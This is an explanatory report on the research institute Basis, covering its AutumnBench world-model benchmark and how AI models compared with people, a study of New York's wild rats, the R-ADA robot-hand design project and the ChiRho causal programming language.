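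People who often cook in their own kitchen can estimate when the food in a covered pot will be done, plan a meal, and notice that somebody has moved the knives. They can do this because they have a world model, an internal model of how their surroundings work. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI systems can learn a model that is useful in so many ways.

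Eight of the eleven people who wrote the paper were at Basis, and two of the others, Tenenbaum and Ellis, advise the institute. Warrier joined in August 2024 as a research trainee under Tavares to work on the Modeling, Abstraction, and Reasoning Agents (MARA) project. Warrier presented a poster on AutumnBench at an ICML workshop in July 2025, and the full paper appeared at ICML 2026.

Many tests of AI in games measure only the score. A player can score well by memorising good moves, without understanding the game well enough to answer any other question about it. AutumnBench therefore separates learning from testing:

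1. Players find out what kind of question to expect, but not the question itself.
2. They explore a small grid world for as long as they like. They can press an arrow key, click a cell, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. There are no points to win.
3. The software turns the question into a modified version of the world with a goal, and scores players only on what they do there.

Warrier and colleagues write the third step as a function, τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H), where M is the original world, ξ is the question, M′ is the modified world, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of moves. The question is about M as a whole, so remembering what happened during exploration may not be enough. For example, whether an object can ever reach a certain corner depends on every possible sequence of moves, including those the player never tried.

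Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Hidden states:** Players step through a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid, then choose which of six pictures belongs under the mask in the last frame.
- **Planning:** Players have to turn part of the grid into a target pattern, without resetting.
- **Changed rules:** One rule changes while they play, and players have to find the first frame that would have been impossible under the old rules.

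There are 43 worlds with three tasks each, for a total of 129 tasks. The worlds include Atari-style games, the strategy game Nim, and simple simulations of growing plants and building sandcastles. All are written in Autumn, a language from the founders' earlier work at MIT. Most are 16-by-16 grids, and 17 involve chance, so the same move can have different results.

The team recruited 517 people online, gave each of them five tasks of one type, and collected 20 attempts at every task. They first tested five AI models and later added a sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether a newer model would find the test easy. The models received each grid as a table of colour names and had one attempt per task. The team also included random play in the results to find out how hard the tasks were.

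| | Overall | Hidden states | Planning | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (composite) | 90.2% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% |
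| Random play | – | 16.7% | 39.9% | – |

The human score of 90% uses the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each task. Warrier and colleagues chose this to represent an "average engaged human", because many online participants seemed to make little effort. On a task with no partial credit, this method gives people full marks whenever five of the 20 succeed. The average participant must have scored lower than 90%, and the models had no comparable allowance for bad attempts. The gap between people and models is probably real, but smaller than the table suggests.

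On planning, pressing keys at random also reached the goal more often than any of the first five models did. The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because random play had up to 1,000 steps to reach the goal. Claude 4 Sonnet's complete record of a task averaged about 13,000 tokens, or pieces of text, which is far too short to hold 1,000 grids. Still, the models were free to keep trying and usually failed.

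The changed-rule tasks show another weakness. An answer more than one step too early scores zero, while a late answer scores less the later it is, but never less than about 0.2. Qwen averaged 0.077, so it must have scored zero on at least three-fifths of these tasks, either by reporting a change too early or by never giving a valid answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than the older models on the other two kinds of task but no better than o3 on this kind.

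### Why did people do better?

Warrier and colleagues say this is because people ran better experiments and were more willing to change their minds. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were waits, while resets and waits together made up less than 7% of each model's actions. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to find out what difference one change makes. The models' actions before and after a reset had much less in common.

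Sonnet's notes on one world show why waiting matters. The world contained a single blue cell. Sonnet pressed the right arrow, saw the cell move left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. It then decided that three of the four arrow keys moved the cell left and that clicking did nothing. During the test, the cell moved when nobody pressed anything, and new cells appeared after clicks. The cell had probably been moving by chance. Sonnet could have found this out by waiting for a few turns, but its notes don't mention trying that. It mistook what happened after a key press for an effect of the key press, an error that causal reasoning is meant to prevent.

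The evidence suggests that better exploration leads to better scores, but doesn't prove it. People triggered 92.5% of the rules in each world on average, while the models triggered between 69% and 83%. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they triggered more of the rules, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. But some worlds may be easier both to explore and to answer questions about. To settle this, researchers would have to make a model reset more often and see whether its score improved. Warrier and colleagues left that experiment for later.

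Better exploration may not be enough either. A program that the team gave each world's true rules still did worse than the human composite on all three tasks. One explanation for the planning result is that the program searched at most ten moves ahead. For hidden states, Warrier and colleagues consider this program the upper limit for any system that works by predicting the next frame. People can beat such a limit only if the program used its knowledge badly or the composite overstates how well people do.

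The wording of the instructions also affected the models' scores. On a sample of 24 tasks, Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with one of the alternatives. Warrier and colleagues describe the differences between prompts as modest, and no prompt brought any model close to the human score. With only 24 tasks and one attempt at each, the ranking of the models isn't very reliable.

### Newer models and another interactive test

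There seem to be no published AutumnBench scores for any model newer than Claude Opus 4.6. The best indication of how newer models would do comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving its earlier reasoning.

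With that system, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So the claim that people explore more efficiently than AI may no longer be true of the best models, though it was well supported for the ones Basis tested. AutumnBench differs from ARC-AGI-3 in ways that could make it harder. For example, ARC-AGI-3 has no randomness, and AutumnBench's changed-rules task requires a player to notice that something it learned is no longer true. But Astra would very likely still score much higher than 40% on AutumnBench.

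ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact, code-like shorthand and used it to plan. In a separate setup where it could run programs, Astra built a model of one maze game's moving guards and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This supports the founders' bet that programs are a good way to represent knowledge. But Astra invented the notation as it went along, without a language like Autumn, so a general-purpose model may be able to do much of what Basis wanted its specialised software to do.

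### What AutumnBench left behind

AutumnBench's software is public. It includes the code for testing AI models and a new interpreter for Autumn that works in a web browser and from the programming languages Python and Julia. Other researchers can add worlds or connect their own systems, though Warrier and colleagues keep some tasks private so that models can't train on the answers. They hope others will apply the same protocol to robots or to several agents at once.

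This fits half of the founding plan. Basis learned from Autumn that a learner should choose its own experiments, and it built a general way to measure how well learners do this, but it did not build a better learner. The published comparison consists of other companies' models, random play and the program that already knew the rules. Basis's stated challenge in this area is to make machines that discover things as children do. AutumnBench can measure how far machines are from that goal, but it does not improve them.

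It isn't clear who paid for the work. Warrier and colleagues thank the research group Tufa Labs for "support and feedback", which may or may not mean money, and mention a Canadian doctoral fellowship for one team member but no grant to Basis. The money most likely came from the institute's general funds, which the founders wanted to use to pay for projects.

### New York's rats

The rat study belongs to a challenge that Basis calls "collaborative intelligent systems", which covers how groups of animals or people work together. Scientists know much less about how rats live outside than about rats in laboratories. Mackevicius, Ralph Peterson, Dmitry Batenkov and Ahmed El Hady, a neuroscientist who studies collective behaviour, recorded rats at night in the places where they live and published a preprint in 2025.

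The Transmitter's *Hitting city streets to record rat behaviors*, an interview with Mackevicius and Peterson, gives the three sites as the Union Square subway station, a wooded part of Central Park and a street corner in Harlem. Thermal cameras showed the warm animals against the cooler ground, and ultrasonic recorders picked up calls too high for people to hear. In an ordinary video, a rat near the camera looks bigger than one further away. According to Scientific American's *New York City's Rats Have a Secret Nightlife*, Batenkov converted the recordings into three dimensions so that the team could measure the animals' size and movement properly. Scientific American dates the fieldwork to the summer of 2025, but The Transmitter dates it to 2024.

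Laboratory rats usually make calls at around 22 kilohertz when something is wrong, such as when they sense danger. The most interesting finding is that the city rats also made these calls in other situations, including while looking for food. One rat called from inside a rubbish bag. This may mean that the calls have more uses than laboratory work suggested, or that looking for food on a New York pavement is frightening. A recording of a call and its setting can't show which explanation is right without other evidence of how the rat felt.

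The team also saw smaller rats, probably juveniles, moving in groups of up to 20, while some very large rats went out alone. Peterson suggests that the large rats may have a special role, such as finding food or bringing information back to the colony. That would be a form of cooperation, but a simpler explanation is that older rats are more confident. To show that the rats divide up their work, the team would need to track individual rats and check whether the others benefit from what the lone rats do.

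Mackevicius told Scientific American that, in one recording, the rats' calls were louder than a passing ambulance. This shows that street noise need not drown out the calls, which is useful for monitoring rats by sound, but not that rats are louder than sirens, since loudness in a recording depends on distance. The recordings also confirmed that the subway was the noisiest site and the park the quietest. The team hopes to find out whether rats call more loudly in noisier places.

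The work could also have practical uses. With a network of cheap sensors, the city could see where rats are increasing, and knowing more about the places rats avoid could help people design buildings and store rubbish. Mackevicius argues for making places unattractive to rats, which dislike open spaces. Rat control is the sort of problem the founders had in mind, since it matters to many people and needs both scientists and local officials.

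### A grant to study how rats feel

Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has given Mackevicius $100,000 for further work. The first aim of the project, *Environmental drivers of welfare in urban rats*, is to test whether signs of emotion from laboratory research, including calls, posture and surface temperature, also work in the city. This could help settle what the 22-kilohertz calls mean. The team will then model how features of the surroundings predict these signs, to identify places where rats seem to have good or bad experiences.

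The charity doesn't date the grant. If the grant came after the 2025 preprint, as its aims suggest, the money belongs to fiscal 2026 or later and can't be part of the unidentified income in fiscal 2025. The source of funding for the original fieldwork is unknown.

The second aim raises a causal problem that should interest Basis. Suppose rats make fewer distress calls in parks than in subway stations. The park might make them calmer, or calmer rats might choose to live there. A model that only predicts the calls would work equally well in both cases, but building more sheltered spaces for rats would have different results in each. To find out what a change would do, the team needs causal reasoning and, ideally, an experiment that changes a site.

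The study contributes less clearly to general software than to biology. Basis said it wanted this challenge to produce open-source tools for scientists, policymakers and the public. Peterson told The Transmitter that the team is working on software to reconstruct a scene in three dimensions and recognise what is in it, such as trees, fences, burrows and food. The next step would be to infer from the rats' movements what they care about. Software that infers goals from behaviour could help researchers study people, robots or other animals, so this part fits the founding plan well.

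So far, though, AI seems to have helped the rat research mostly, rather than the reverse. Mackevicius says studies like this are possible because of new AI tools that didn't work a few years ago. This is a good way to do biology, but the project will be a good challenge problem in the founders' sense only if the methods the team develops for rats end up in software that other projects use.

### R-ADA, an automated robot designer

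Tavares leads R-ADA ("A Rational Automated Design Agent"), and ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds it. ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* lists it as an active project in a £94 million programme to make robots better at handling objects. Its team is one of 26 developing new hardware for the programme, such as robot hands, muscles and touch-sensitive skin.

Going by the founding document's short description, the language models in this project would presumably propose a robot hand, draw it in a design program, simulate how it grips various objects, and revise the design. "Rational" probably refers to computational rationality, which emphasizes that computing time is limited. A detailed simulation of a hand can take a long time, so a good designer has to decide which ideas to simulate and which to reject after a rough calculation.

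If that is the plan, R-ADA fits Basis's research well. Engineers can write a design as a program, with a command for each joint and finger, so finding a hand that meets a specification is a form of program synthesis. Improving the hand involves causal questions, such as whether it would still have dropped the cup if its thumb had been longer. A system that could answer such questions about robot hands might also help design bridges or medical devices.

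The founders also wanted to know whether a project needed Basis, and the case is weaker on that point. ARIA is funding several other teams with similar aims, including one at EPFL in Switzerland that is working on generating designs for robot hands and one at Cambridge that is working on developing a robot's hardware and control system together. Basis was still looking for a robotics specialist in 2026, so its advantage would have to come from its reasoning software.

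The size of the grant is unclear, because ARIA states a budget for the programme but not for each team. Dividing £94 million by 26 would be misleading, since the programme was still inviting new proposals in late 2026. R-ADA has no known results yet. Until Basis publishes a design, a test of a physical hand or some reusable code, the project shows what the institute wants to do and that it can attract public money, but not whether its approach works.

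### ChiRho and the software the projects should share

ChiRho, Basis's open-source language, extends Pyro to causal and counterfactual questions. Of the institute's projects, it comes closest to the common software the founders planned. Basis presents it as an example of its intended main research output, a "unified, growing body of open-source software".

To find out in Pyro whether the grass would still have been wet with the sprinkler off, a programmer could copy the inferred weather by hand into a second version of the program. That's easy with three lines of code, but a model of an epidemic might contain thousands of uncertain quantities, and forgetting to copy one could give the wrong answer. A causal language does this copying automatically, so the programmer can write one model and specify only what should be different.

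Researchers could already answer such questions with Omega, so the idea was not new to Basis. The advantage of building on Pyro is that they can keep using its methods for fitting large models to data. The project follows the founders' plan quite closely, since it combines Tavares's earlier work on counterfactuals with Bingham's on practical inference.

ChiRho's exact release date is unclear. If it was the "core technology release" that Basis was working towards in fiscal 2023, it came out after July 2022. Basis was listing it on its website by July 2025. It is also unclear how actively Basis has developed ChiRho since its release, though the departure of Witty and Agrawal may have slowed progress.

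There is also no sign that the three projects share ChiRho. Warrier and colleagues don't include it in their list of the software behind AutumnBench. The rat researchers could use it to study how changing a site would affect the animals, but Mackevicius and Peterson don't mention it in either magazine. It is unknown whether R-ADA uses it. Among Basis's known projects, the DARPA subcontract is the best match because that work included causal inference.
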